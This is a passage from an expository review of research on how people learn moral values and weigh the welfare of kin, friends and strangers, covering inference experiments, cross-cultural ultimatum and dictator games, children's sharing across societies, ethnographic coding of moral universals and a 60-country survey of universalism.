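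These findings are compatible because a child gives up nothing by saying that somebody else has to help, so a six-year-old can believe that everyone must help everyone and still not share sweets. Marshall and Wilks suggest that young children may apply a general rule that helping is obligatory. If so, their answers do not yet reflect a set of weights, and over the next few years they learn when the rule stops applying. On present evidence, children's ideas of duty narrow as they get older while their own generosity probably grows, and neither change has to begin with the family.

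### Taking over the values of someone one loves

A child who has learned her neighbours' views still needs a reason to share them. In *Moral alchemy* (2017), Rachel Magid and Laura Schulz argued that affection can be that reason. Suppose a man does not care whether people wear shoes indoors, but his wife cares a great deal. Because he ought to care about what matters to her, wearing shoes indoors becomes a way of treating her badly. Their experiments confirmed their prediction that people would see such behaviour as more morally important when a loved one cared about it more than they did.

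This supports the idea behind external alignment, that people adopt the values of those they care about. But the husband could take off his shoes purely for his wife's sake, without caring about shoes himself. The utility formula already covers this case, since he gives weight to her utility and dirty floors lower it. His own values would have changed only if he still minded about shoes when she was not affected. To detect such a change, researchers need to measure what people value before and after they learn about somebody else's values, using choices that do not affect that person.

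### Learning to refuse an unfair advantage

Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, used this design with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver a split of about 100 cents, and if the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. Receivers often reject a 90:10 split, in which the proposer keeps 90 cents, but rarely reject a 10:90 split, which is just as unequal but in their favour. Children begin to object to getting less than others at about age 4, but to getting more only at about age 8, and many adults never object to getting more.

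Each of the two experiments had 200 American adults, who first responded to offers for themselves. They then decided for another receiver, the Teacher, and after each decision they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. For half of the participants, the Teacher rejected only splits that gave the Teacher less than the proposer, while for the rest the Teacher also rejected splits that gave the Teacher more. In the first experiment, this phase contained 20 offers of each of five kinds, from 90:10 to 10:90. Finally, the participants responded for themselves again, this time to new proposers. The researchers had invented the Teacher and all the proposers, but the main results stayed the same when they excluded participants who had doubted the Teacher was real.

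Participants changed their own choices in the direction of their Teacher's. Those whose Teacher rejected favourable splits increased their own rejections of 30:70 splits by 10 percentage points more than those whose Teacher accepted such splits, and of 10:90 splits by 15 points more. Their fairness ratings for these splits also fell by about one point more on a seven-point scale. The two groups did not differ in their responses to equal or unfavourable splits.

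The participants could have learned this in at least two ways. In a simple reinforcement-learning model, a learner keeps a separate value for accepting and for rejecting each kind of offer, and adjusts it after feedback:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The reward is 1 if the choice matched the Teacher's preference and 0 otherwise. If the value of rejecting a 30:70 split starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, one reward of 1 raises it to 0.6. The learner has copied a response to 30:70 splits, but its values for 10:90 splits have not changed.

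In the preference-inference model, the learner instead estimates two numbers that describe the Teacher, envy and guilt:

value of accepting = share − envy × (amount below 50) − guilt × (amount above 50)

Rejecting always has a value of 0. If the Teacher turns down a share of 70, then 70 − guilt × 20 must be negative, so guilt must be above 3.5. This means each cent above an equal share bothers the Teacher more than losing 3.5 cents would. If the learner's estimate of guilt was 1, a learning rate of 0.2 moves it a fifth of the way towards this limit, to 1.5. The Teacher would turn down a share of 90 if guilt were above only 90 / 40 = 2.25. A learner who concludes that the Teacher's guilt is above 3.5 will therefore also expect the Teacher to reject 10:90 splits, even without having seen one.

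Zhang and colleagues compared seven models of the participants' choices for the Teacher, with a penalty for extra parameters. The preference-inference model fitted best, ahead of even a reinforcement-learning model that could extend what it learned to similar offers. But a model with fixed envy and guilt, in which participants learned nothing, also fitted better than the three simplest reinforcement-learning models. Those three may have done badly partly because they described participants' existing attitudes poorly.

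The second experiment gives stronger evidence because participants received no feedback about 90:10 or 10:90 splits. Those whose Teacher rejected 30:70 splits still increased their own rejections of 10:90 splits by 12 percentage points more than the other group, which would not have happened if they had only copied a response to each kind of offer. The preference-inference model again fitted best. However, participants might have adopted a rule such as "turn down anything uneven" without estimating how strongly the Teacher felt, and none of the seven models included an explicit rule.

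Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. The other group's Teacher accepted favourable splits, so some of the difference may have arisen because participants in that group learned to accept them. A Teacher with no consistent preferences would have made a better comparison. An earlier study of unfavourable splits included such a Teacher, and people's choices changed little without consistent teaching. The journal *eLife* rated the new work important but its evidence incomplete. Participants also made their final choices soon after the lessons, so the experiments do not show whether the change would last.

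A larger gap between these experiments and the 2017 model is that the participants learned to object to inequality, for which the model's formula has no term, rather than to care more about the proposer. A receiver who rejects a 10:90 split gives up 90 cents and costs the proposer 10 cents. Nobody who puts a positive weight on both players' welfare, and on nothing else, would do that. The experiments therefore support the idea that people infer values from other people's choices and partly adopt them, but they do not show that people acquire weights on kin, friends and strangers this way.

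External alignment does not explain the change very well either. In that account, a learner moves towards the people she values, so an anonymous Teacher should have had almost no influence. Perhaps the participants took the Teacher's preferences as a sign of what people generally think is fair. Zhang and colleagues suggest varying the number and identity of the teachers, which would help to test this. If affection matters as much as the 2017 model assumes, a friend should change people's choices far more than a stranger would.

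### Habits and inferences

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, seem to support the opposite view, that moral learning is largely habitual. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 adults who were learning to avoid electric shocks, either for themselves or for another participant. On each trial, a person chose one of two pictures. Each picture led to its own coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other picture's zone about 30% of the time. A second choice in that zone then led to either a shock or no shock.

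Suppose a participant chooses the left picture, lands in the zone it seldom leads to, and the other participant gets a shock. If she uses model-based learning, she plans ahead with a mental map of what leads where, so she will choose the left picture again because it usually leads somewhere else. If she uses model-free learning, she learns by habit and will switch because her last choice ended badly.

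People used both planning and habit, but relied more on habit when the shocks were for somebody else. In a model that mixed the two, the share of planning was 0.55 for their own shocks and 0.45 for the other participant's. The difference came from their choices after causing pain. They switched more often when the other person had received the shock, even if switching made little sense. Reduced attention doesn't explain this, because they responded just as quickly in both conditions and planned no less in the simpler analysis. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and the sample was small, so the result needs replication.

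The two sets of results do not conflict, because the participants were learning different things. In Lockwood and colleagues' experiment, they already wanted to avoid shocks and had to learn which pictures led to them. In the ultimatum game, they had to learn what another person wanted. A girl might do both, inferring from her mother's choices that cousins matter and then learning by trial and error which jokes make her cousin cry.

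Researchers could reasonably disagree about how people learn to punish unfair offers. In the earlier study of unfavourable splits, simple reinforcement learning described people's choices reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it did so because it roughly matches the choices people make when they infer a preference, and that the difference becomes clear only when people judge a kind of offer on which they have had no feedback.

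*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) shows how a weight and learning from experience can work together. Participants chose between two symbols. One usually earned them more money but gave another person a painful shock, and the other usually earned them less money but gave the other person a painless shock. Of the 79 online participants, 29 mostly spared the other person, 24 mostly took the money, and 26 had no clear preference.

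After ten trials, the researchers sometimes announced that the money or the shocks would stop. People who had been choosing mainly for the money changed their choices when the money was due to stop, before they had seen any new results. Those who had been sparing the other person did the same when the shocks were due to stop. People seem to have tracked money and shocks separately and combined them with a personal weight. If they had stored only one overall value for each symbol, they would have kept choosing the one that had worked so far. In a separate task, the same weight predicted how much the participants who had brain scans would give up to help.

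The weight people put on others also affected what they learned. Fornari and colleagues asked how likely each symbol was to bring a high payment or a painful shock. People who had mostly spared the other person reported a bigger difference between the symbols in the chance of a shock, and those who had mostly taken the money reported a bigger difference in the chance of a high payment. Someone who cares little about other people may therefore know less about how his choices affect them. An observer who assumes that such a person knows the consequences will mistake some of his ignorance for indifference and underestimate the weight he puts on others.

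## Economic games across societies

Marshall, Gollwitzer and colleagues found that people in different countries disagree about who has to help whom. People can hold such opinions without giving anything up, so anthropologists and economists have also watched people in many societies divide real money or food, mostly in dictator and ultimatum games. In a dictator game, anything one player gives the other is a pure gift. In an ultimatum game, a player may also make a large offer out of fear that the other will refuse a smaller one, which would leave both with nothing.

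### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

For years almost all the players in economic games were university students, who behaved much alike wherever researchers tested them. In the ultimatum game, students offer 40 to 45% of the money on average, and their most common offer is half. They refuse offers of 20% about half the time. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, who live mainly off small forest gardens in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average and refused only one of 21 offers.

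Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, compared 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. In all, 564 pairs of anonymous players divided sums worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25% to 57%:

| Society | Main livelihood | Average offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | 4 of 20 |
| Aché | Gardens and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
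| Orma | Herding | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Tsimane | Gardens | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga | Gardens | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua | Gardens | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The Lamalera divided packs of cigarettes because using cash would have looked like gambling. The researcher had made up the offers they refused.

Purely selfish players who expected their partners to be selfish too would offer as little as possible, but such offers were not common anywhere. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, the project's 2001 summary, concluded that pure self-interest did not describe any of the societies. Responders varied as much as proposers. Nearly half of the offers to the Tsimane were 30% or less, and they accepted every one, whereas the Hadza refused 9 of 21 offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of New Guinea turned down offers above half about as often as offers below it.

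Some of the apparent generosity may have been caution. Henrich and colleagues calculated which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given how often people in her society refused. In every society where they could calculate this, the average offer was higher, clearly so in about half of them. But proposers did not know the refusal rates, and most of the average offers would make sense for someone who assumed the worst about them. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. Three of the societies played it, and the Orma gave 31%, the Tsimane 32% and the Hadza 20%. These gifts were 60 to 86% as large as the same societies' ultimatum offers, so fear of refusal probably explains less than half of what people offered.

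Two features of daily life predicted which societies offered more. One was how far people depend on cooperating with others outside the immediate family to make a living. The other was an index of market integration, which combined how much people trade with the size of their settlements and the complexity of their politics. With each society ranked on both, the best-fitting equation was

average offer (%) = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

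The Lamalera, who hunt whales in large crews, scored 7 and 9, so the equation predicts 52%. The Machiguenga, whose families are almost self-sufficient, scored 1 and 4.5, so it predicts 34%. The actual figures were 57% and 26%, so the predictions are in the right order but understate the gap. The equation accounted for 47% of the variation between societies.

The scores were rough, because the fieldworkers set them by standing in a line, comparing their societies with their neighbours' and swapping places until nobody needed to move. Procedures also differed from site to site, but this cannot fully explain the differences in offers, because one researcher used the same procedure with two societies and got average offers of 43% from the Achuar and 25% from the Quichua.

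Sex, age, schooling and wealth did not predict an individual's offer once the researchers accounted for her group, but the group explained only about 12% of the variation between individuals. This limits what the learner in the 2017 model gains from estimating a group average. Knowing that someone is Tsimane improves a guess about her offer only a little. A whole society may also be too large a group to average over, since Hadza in the biggest camp offered 40% and those in smaller camps offered 27%.

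### Markets, religion and the size of communities

The rankings were the weakest part of the first project, so a second project replaced them with measurements. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, including five from the first round. They measured a community's market integration as the average share of calories that its households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. This share ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100% in Accra and rural Missouri.

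Offers rose by 2 to 3.4 percentage points for every 20-point rise in market integration, after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. In the dictator game, average offers ranged from 26% to 47%, and market integration accounted for 52% of the variation between populations. New Guinea was again an exception, because people there made fairly high offers although they bought little of their food.

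Christians and Muslims offered about 6 points more than other people in the dictator game and 10 points more in the ultimatum game. But few participants belonged to neither religion, and those who did were concentrated in a few places. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent, and they call the result tentative.

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues also added a game in which a third player can pay to punish an unfair division. If the first player keeps $90 of $100, a third player with $50 can spend $10 to take $30 from him. People in larger communities were much more willing to punish in both this and the ultimatum game. According to the fitted model, as a community grows from 50 to 5,000 people, the most common response changes from accepting any offer to insisting on half. The researchers suggest that a small community can rely on reputation, which people can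 escape in a large one.

Their broader explanation is that markets spread along with norms of fair dealing between strangers. The data fit this but also fit the reverse, in which markets grow where people already deal fairly with strangers.

### From an offer to a weight

Gifts in these games can't be read directly as weights in the 2017 model. The woman in the worked example gives a unit of her own welfare a weight of 0.4 and a unit of an unrelated group member's welfare a weight of 0.12. If a dollar always adds the same welfare, she loses 0.28 with each dollar she gives away, so she keeps everything. Someone who valued the other player more than herself would give everything, so fixed weights don't explain why anyone would choose to give 30%.

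Partial gifts make sense if extra money matters less the more one has. Suppose each doubling of a player's winnings adds the same amount of welfare. The best share to give is then

weight on the other player / (weight on the other player + weight on oneself)

For the woman, this is 0.12 / 0.52, or 23%. The lowest and highest average offers in the 2010 dictator games were 26% and 47%. By the same formula, these would mean that people counted an anonymous neighbour's welfare 0.35 and 0.89 times as much as their own.

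The higher figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that people who started with equal winnings would give up almost $9 so that a neighbour could gain $10. Delton and colleagues' American students had an average ratio of only 0.34 even towards acquaintances. Players who divide a windfall equally are probably following a rule about windfalls. In the first project's ultimatum games, 65% of Shona proposers in Zimbabwe offered exactly half, which looks more like a rule than like many people happening to have the same weights. A learner that inferred weights from such gifts would therefore expect far too much generosity in other situations. The games are convincing evidence that societies differ in how people share, but much weaker evidence of how much people value a neighbour's welfare.

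### When children's choices diverge

If children acquire these habits from the people around them, children in different societies should start out fairly similar and become less alike as they get older. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in Los Angeles and Fiji and among the Aka of central Africa, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia. They also tested 120 adults from all of these populations except the Martu.

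Each child sat opposite another child she knew and chose between two trays of food. In the costly game, one tray held a treat for each of them, and the other held two for her and none for her partner. In the costless game, she got one treat either way and decided only whether her partner got one too. She also made both choices with nobody opposite her, which showed how often she picked the equal tray when no partner would benefit.

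With a partner present, children picked the equal tray 60% of the time in the costless game and 34% in the costly one. Without a partner, the figures were 51% and 22%. Costless sharing increased with age at about the same rate in all six societies. Costly sharing decreased in all of them until about age 7 to 9. After that, the societies diverged as children's behaviour moved towards that of adults in their own society.

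Societies differ in when, and whether, children give something up to avoid an unequal result. *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2015) describes a game played by 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child could accept or reject a division of treats, and rejection left both with nothing. Some deciders were offered one treat while the other child got four, and others were offered the reverse. Children in all seven societies came to reject getting less, by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in a Maya village in Mexico. They came to reject getting more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and several years later, towards adolescence.

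The Ugandan result counts somewhat against the idea that objecting to getting more than others is a Western norm, though Blake and colleagues note that the schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. They tested no adults, so it is unclear whether the differences between societies followed local adult behaviour. Children elsewhere could also start rejecting an advantage after age 15.

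The best evidence that children respond to norms comes from *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019). In this experiment, 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies faced the choice between sharing and keeping everything, this time with an anonymous partner who was not in the room. Each participant first watched a video of a local adult commenting on the two options. All the adults and some of the children heard that both options were fine. In six of the societies, other children heard either that sharing was right and keeping everything was wrong, or the opposite.

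After the neutral video, 54% of American adults shared, compared with 20% of Shuar and Hadza adults. Children's choices began to follow those of adults in their own society after about age 8, and did so reliably from about age 10. The early decline in costly sharing did not reappear, perhaps because the children had no partner in front of them, so it may result from the 2013 procedure rather than being a stage that all children go through.

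The videos affected children similarly across the societies. Compared with the neutral video, hearing that sharing was right made the odds of sharing more than four times as high, and hearing that keeping everything was right cut them by almost two-thirds. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would have about a 65% chance after the generous message and 14% after the selfish one. The response to the generous message became reliable at about age 6 or 7 and then grew somewhat, although in Berlin and Phoenix it was already reliable by age 4. A statistical model with one age trend for all societies predicted the choices better than a model with a separate trend for each.

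Adults in seven of the societies also judged which message was more correct. People shared more if others in their society favoured the generous message, even when the researchers controlled for each person's own opinion. From about age 8, children's choices also varied with these judgments, but adults' judgments and choices were so closely related that the researchers could not tell which of the two the children were following. In Pune in India and on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, adults were about evenly divided in both their judgments and their choices, and older children shared less than adults. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that a norm is harder to learn when adults disagree about it. The learner in the 2017 model would also struggle there, because its spread of weights is fixed and it cannot learn that people agree more in some societies than in others.

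Children's willingness to punish unfairness towards others seems to develop more uniformly. In a separate experiment with 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues found that children started to do this in middle childhood, and that it developed similarly in every society. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 and found that children in all six countries opposed unfair sharing. They also report that American and Canadian children punished more when they gave up nothing to do so, while Ugandan children punished selfishness more when they had to give something up.

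### Learning and the other explanations

If children from different societies start out alike and later behave like the adults around them, they have probably learned from those adults. Both observations need checking, and the early similarity is the less certain one. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* describes an experiment in which 3- and 5-year-olds from seven cultural groups could share food with the experimenter. In four groups the most common choice was to keep everything, and selfishness declined with age in several groups but not all. Children may share differently with an adult stranger than with a playmate, but some differences between groups may well exist before age 5.

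The later divergence could have arisen because children in some places understood the game better than children elsewhere. House, Silk and colleagues tested this by having children choose between two treats for each child and one for each child, where there is no reason to take the smaller amount. Children in all six societies generally took the larger amount by about age 5, well before their choices diverged in the game where sharing meant giving up a treat. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the children who had taken the larger amount. Unfamiliarity with the task should also have affected the game where sharing didn't mean giving up a treat, but the same children used the same trays in that game and their choices did not diverge.

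Wealth is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a treat means more to a hungry child, and hunger would make sharing harder only in the costly game. But wealth should affect young children at least as much as older ones, and the differences between societies appeared late in childhood. Among adults in the 2010 study, market integration predicted offers after controlling for income and wealth. Blake and colleagues also found the same pattern within societies whether the rewards were more or less valuable.

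School is a more serious possibility, since in many places children start school shortly before their choices diverge. In the first round of adult experiments, years of schooling were not consistently related to offers, and the less educated Tsimane offered more. That doesn't rule out an effect in childhood. But if school makes children share more, it may do so by teaching them a norm, as the Ugandan schools may have done. Children would then still be learning to share, and the open question would be who teaches them.

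Slow biological maturation is not a sufficient explanation either. It could explain why all children change at about the same age, but not why they come to resemble their own society's adults, unless populations differ in some inherited tendency that appears late. The videos count against that explanation, because children were randomly assigned a message and a single message changed what they did. However, the children may have just done what an adult seemed to want, and nobody checked whether they still shared a week later. All of these studies also compared different children at different ages rather than following the same children as they changed.

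Children may learn their society's norm before their behaviour diverges from that of children elsewhere. House, Silk and colleagues cite a study in which American children said at age 3 or 4 that they should share equally but did not do so until 7 or 8. Amir, Ahl and colleagues tested 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and a Shuar community (*The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, 2026), and found that behaviour generally moved towards the local norm in middle childhood. Duke University reports that children often knew the right answer about honesty before they consistently acted on it, and that adults and children in all five societies agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes.

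In the terms of the 2017 model, children may infer other people's values several years before adopting them. External alignment does not explain such a delay, or why a five-year-old who loves her parents and knows what they think is right would keep both treats.

### What an anonymous partner leaves out

In most of these games, players do not know who the other player is, or children are paired with others of similar age from the same community. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues wanted anonymity because players who cannot tell whether a partner is a relative, a friend or a superior have to rely on local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships. The games therefore show how people weigh their own interests against a neighbour's, but not how they weigh a brother's against a stranger's, as the official in the hiring case has to do.

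Two people can behave identically in every such game, however many rounds they play, and still disagree about whether to hire a brother. The woman in the worked example puts 0.3 on kin and 0.05 on direct reciprocity. Suppose a colleague has these two weights reversed and is otherwise the same. Neither weight applies to an anonymous neighbour, so by the earlier calculation both women would give 23%. But when everyone affected belongs to the in-group, the first woman counts her brother 2.5 times as much as another candidate, while the second counts hers only 1.25 times as much. Hiring the brother required a factor above 1.5, so only the first woman hires hers.

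Anonymity can also make people look less generous than they are in daily life. Hadza adults gave little in dictator games, but *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) reports that Hadza children share food with one another, more often and in larger amounts as they get older. Some of this sharing may favour kin, but most pairs of children shared in both directions, whether or not they were related. Anonymous games prevent this kind of reciprocity because nobody can return a favour to an unknown giver. House, Silk and colleagues likewise caution that people in all six societies they studied cooperate a great deal in daily life, and that their game may not predict everyday behaviour in any of them.

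Games that vary the recipient come closer to measuring how much weight people give to different people's welfare. *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School* (Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson, 2019) compared 46 preschoolers with 52 children of about 10. The preschoolers shared fairly evenly with different kinds of recipients, while the older children shared more selectively. This resembles what Marshall and colleagues found for judgments of duty, and a game with one anonymous partner would not have shown this difference. The study did not compare societies. The earlier measurements in Bangladesh, in Indonesia and among the Shuar also varied the recipient, though the Shuar divided only imaginary money.

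Amir and colleagues' study also suggests that the partner matters more to children as they grow up. Boston College reports that the researchers found three strategies: taking as much as possible, cooperating generally, and cooperating depending on the partner. All three became more common with age, to different degrees in different societies. A child who uses the third strategy may be responding to how her partner behaves rather than to who he is to her. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have children in several societies divide the same treats with a cousin, a classmate and a stranger who had all behaved alike.

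## Surveys and ethnographic records across societies

Games with anonymous partners leave out what relatives, fellow villagers and outsiders owe one another. Anthropologists often report these obligations in ethnographies, which describe how a people lives, and researchers can ask about them directly in surveys. Both methods record the weights people say they give to others' interests, which are not necessarily the ones they act on.

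### What the ethnographic record agrees on

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory and evolutionary biology to predict seven kinds of behaviour that every society would consider good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. The first three roughly match the principles of kin, in-group and direct reciprocity in the 2017 model.

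The study used a standard sample of 60 societies from every region of the world. Each had at least 1,200 pages of material, and at least one trained anthropologist had lived there for over a year. Searches for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and coded whether the text presented each behaviour as morally good, morally bad or neither. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had found relevant. Agreement before discussion was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but poor for dividing disputed resources, at 0.14. Every disagreement was over whether the text presented a behaviour as good or as neither good nor bad, and the coders resolved them all through discussion.

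| Behaviour | Positive passages | Negative passages | Societies with a positive passage, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

The one negative passage concerns the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a display of dominance, although seven other passages show that they valued respect for property.

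This is good evidence against the idea that some societies see nothing good in helping kin, but we can learn very little from it about trade-offs. The two officials who put weights of 1.2 and 2 on their brothers both think it good to help a brother, so a coder would mark them the same. The codebook also put "giving preferential treatment to your family" under the same heading as "being a loving mother", and counted any passage containing the phrase "family loyalty" as approval. A positive mark for helping kin could therefore mean that a society approves of favouritism, or only that it expects parents to look after their children.

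The theory allows for disapproval when one kind of cooperation gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. A society that condemned an official for hiring his brother would therefore not be a counterexample. Curry and colleagues found nine passages in which helping family conflicted with helping the group, but none treated either duty as bad. From their reading, they had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others. They state that they could not measure this, or how much people within a society disagreed.

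The study is even less informative about whether these 60 societies think people owe strangers anything, because none of the seven behaviours is helping people in general. The coders found plenty of praise for sharing, but they did not count it because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with kin, friends, their group or anyone at all.

Gaps in the table may also come from gaps in the sources. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven values in societies that the sources covered in more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43). They found only one of the values among the Somali, which surely reflects what anthropologists wrote down rather than what the Somali value.

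*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using software to count words associated with each behaviour. It again found most of the seven values in most societies and in all regions, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. The results also agreed with the earlier hand coding. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies happened to contain no exceptions. But counting words is even less useful than human reading for finding out which of two duties took priority. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, lists missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes as weaknesses of this kind of database. Half of the sources in the 60-society study date from 1967 or earlier.

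### A friend who caused an accident

To find out how people rank two duties, a researcher has to make them conflict. The sociologists Samuel Stouffer and Jackson Toby did this in *Role Conflict and Personality* (1951), with 648 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. In their best-known story, you are in a car with a close friend, who hits a pedestrian while driving at least 35 miles an hour in a 20-mile-an-hour zone. Nobody else saw it. Your friend's lawyer says that if you testify that he was driving at 20, it may save him from serious consequences. The study asked students what right the friend had to expect them to protect him. In three other stories, a friend hoped for a favour from a doctor, a theatre critic and a company director respectively. A minority of students sided with the friend over the accident, and they usually sided with the friend in the other stories too.

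The management consultant Fons Trompenaars later presented the accident story to employees of companies in dozens of countries and published the results in *Riding the Waves of Culture*. More than nine in ten respondents in Switzerland, Canada and the United States said they would not give false evidence for the friend, compared with fewer than half in Russia and China and about a third in Venezuela.

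The gap is large, but what it measures is unclear. Suppose a conviction would reduce the friend's welfare by 20 units, and the lie would reduce the pedestrian's by 10 through lost compensation. A witness who gave both men's welfare equal weight would lie. A witness who refuses may care more about his friend than the pedestrian, as nearly everyone does, and still think that an oath forbids lying. Trompenaars called the refusers universalists because they apply the same rule to everybody, which is different from giving everybody's welfare the same weight.

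Trust in the courts could matter as well. Someone who expects the police to take bribes or judges to sentence harshly has more reason to protect a friend, however much he values friendship. Trompenaars noticed in his workshops that when people heard the pedestrian was badly hurt, those from some countries thought it more important to tell the truth, while those from others thought the friend needed them more. His respondents were also mostly managers and other staff of large firms, who may not think like other people in their countries. The story is better evidence of differences in how countries treat a conflict between a friend and a legal duty than of differences in how much they value friends.

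### Dividing $1,000 between someone close and a stranger

A survey question that doesn't involve an oath, a crime or a court comes closer to measuring the weights themselves. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked such a question of 63,788 people in 60 countries with 85% of the world's population. The polling company Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples in late 2020 and early 2021, by telephone except in India and Pakistan. The researchers wanted to measure moral universalism, which here means how little a person's generosity falls off with social distance. The term does not refer here to the view that one morality is valid for everyone.

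Respondents imagined earning $1,000, or a comparable amount in local money, and having to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their own country. The other was a family member, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered two of these five versions of the question, chosen at random, and then divided the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

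Respondents could not keep any of the money, so their answers don't depend on the weight they put on themselves. Cappelen and colleagues interpret the answers with the dictator-game formula above, so the ratio of the two shares equals the ratio of the two weights. A respondent who gives $600 to her brother and $400 to a stranger therefore puts 1.5 times as much weight on her brother as on the stranger, the ratio at which the official in the hiring case was indifferent. The split doesn't measure how generous a person is overall, because someone who cares a great deal about everybody and someone who hardly cares about anybody would both split the money equally.

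On average, people gave about 63% to the closer person. Family received the most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends received the second most in 42. People of the same religion or ethnic background received less than family, friends or neighbours. Sidgwick's observation that people agree more about the order of claims than about their size therefore seems to hold well beyond Victorian England.

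The preference for the closer person varied by country. Respondents gave the more distant person about 26% on average in China, India and Israel, and about 46% in Ethiopia. By the formula, these shares correspond to counting the closer person about 2.8 times and 1.2 times as much as the more distant one. Half of all decisions were exactly equal splits, so some people were probably following a rule instead of weighing anybody's welfare, as in the dictator games.

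Half of the respondents were asked what they would do if they did what was morally right. This wording lowered the average share for the closer person by only 0.6 percentage points. Telling some respondents to assume that both people were equally good made no detectable difference either. Many respondents therefore seem to favour those close to them because they think it is right, not because they fail to live up to their own standards or believe that strangers deserve less. The survey did not ask about officials, but the earlier story about a professor and her cousin's daughter suggests that some of the same people would want officials to be impartial.

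A single number for each person also leaves out differences in how they treat different groups. The way people divided money within their country correlated at only 0.32 with the way they divided it between a compatriot and a foreigner. The first predicted support for reducing inequality at home, while the second was the better predictor of support for helping poor people abroad. These results fit a theory with separate weights for different circles better than one with a single scale from narrow to broad concern.

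### How much a country's average reveals

Differences between countries accounted for only 8.4% of the variation in individuals' universalism. The other 91.6% was between people in the same country, though some of it must be error, such as careless answers. If half of all the variation were error, a person's country would still account for only about 17% of the variation that remained.

The group average would therefore help the learner in the 2017 model very little here. Guessing a person's score from her country's average instead of the world's would reduce the typical error by about 4%. The first project on games in small-scale societies produced a similar result (about 12%), using different methods in much smaller communities.

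The country average would also lose its influence quickly. Suppose half the variation within a country comes from lasting differences between people and half from error. After one survey score from a woman, the best estimate of her true universalism is halfway between that score and her country's average. After three independent scores, her own answers should count for three-quarters of the estimate, so a learner that still relied mainly on the country average would be stereotyping her.

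The differences between Hadza camps suggested that a country may also be too large a group, but other groupings did not help much in the survey. Men gave the more distant person 2.1 points less than women did, people above their country's median age gave 1.9 points less than younger people, and religious people gave 1.2 points less than others. In rich Western countries, college graduates and people in big cities gave more to strangers, but in poor and middle-income countries they gave less. A learner that applied the Western pattern elsewhere would make worse guesses than one that ignored education.

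Differences between countries can matter even if they account for only a small share of the variation between individuals. Across millions of people, a gap of 20 points between Ethiopia and China could affect whom firms hire and which charities raise money. The survey also measured only how people would divide a windfall, and they may agree more closely about what an official should do.

### Tight kinship as an explanation

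In many societies people live with their extended families, work with them and marry relatives. They benefit from being loyal to their extended families because they get almost everything they need from them. Where family ties are looser, people have to find partners among strangers. Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, argues that different moral values developed to support each way of life. Enke found that where family ties were historically tight, people tended to distrust and cheat outsiders but readily helped members of their own group who were in need. They also put more emphasis on loyalty, conformity and shame.

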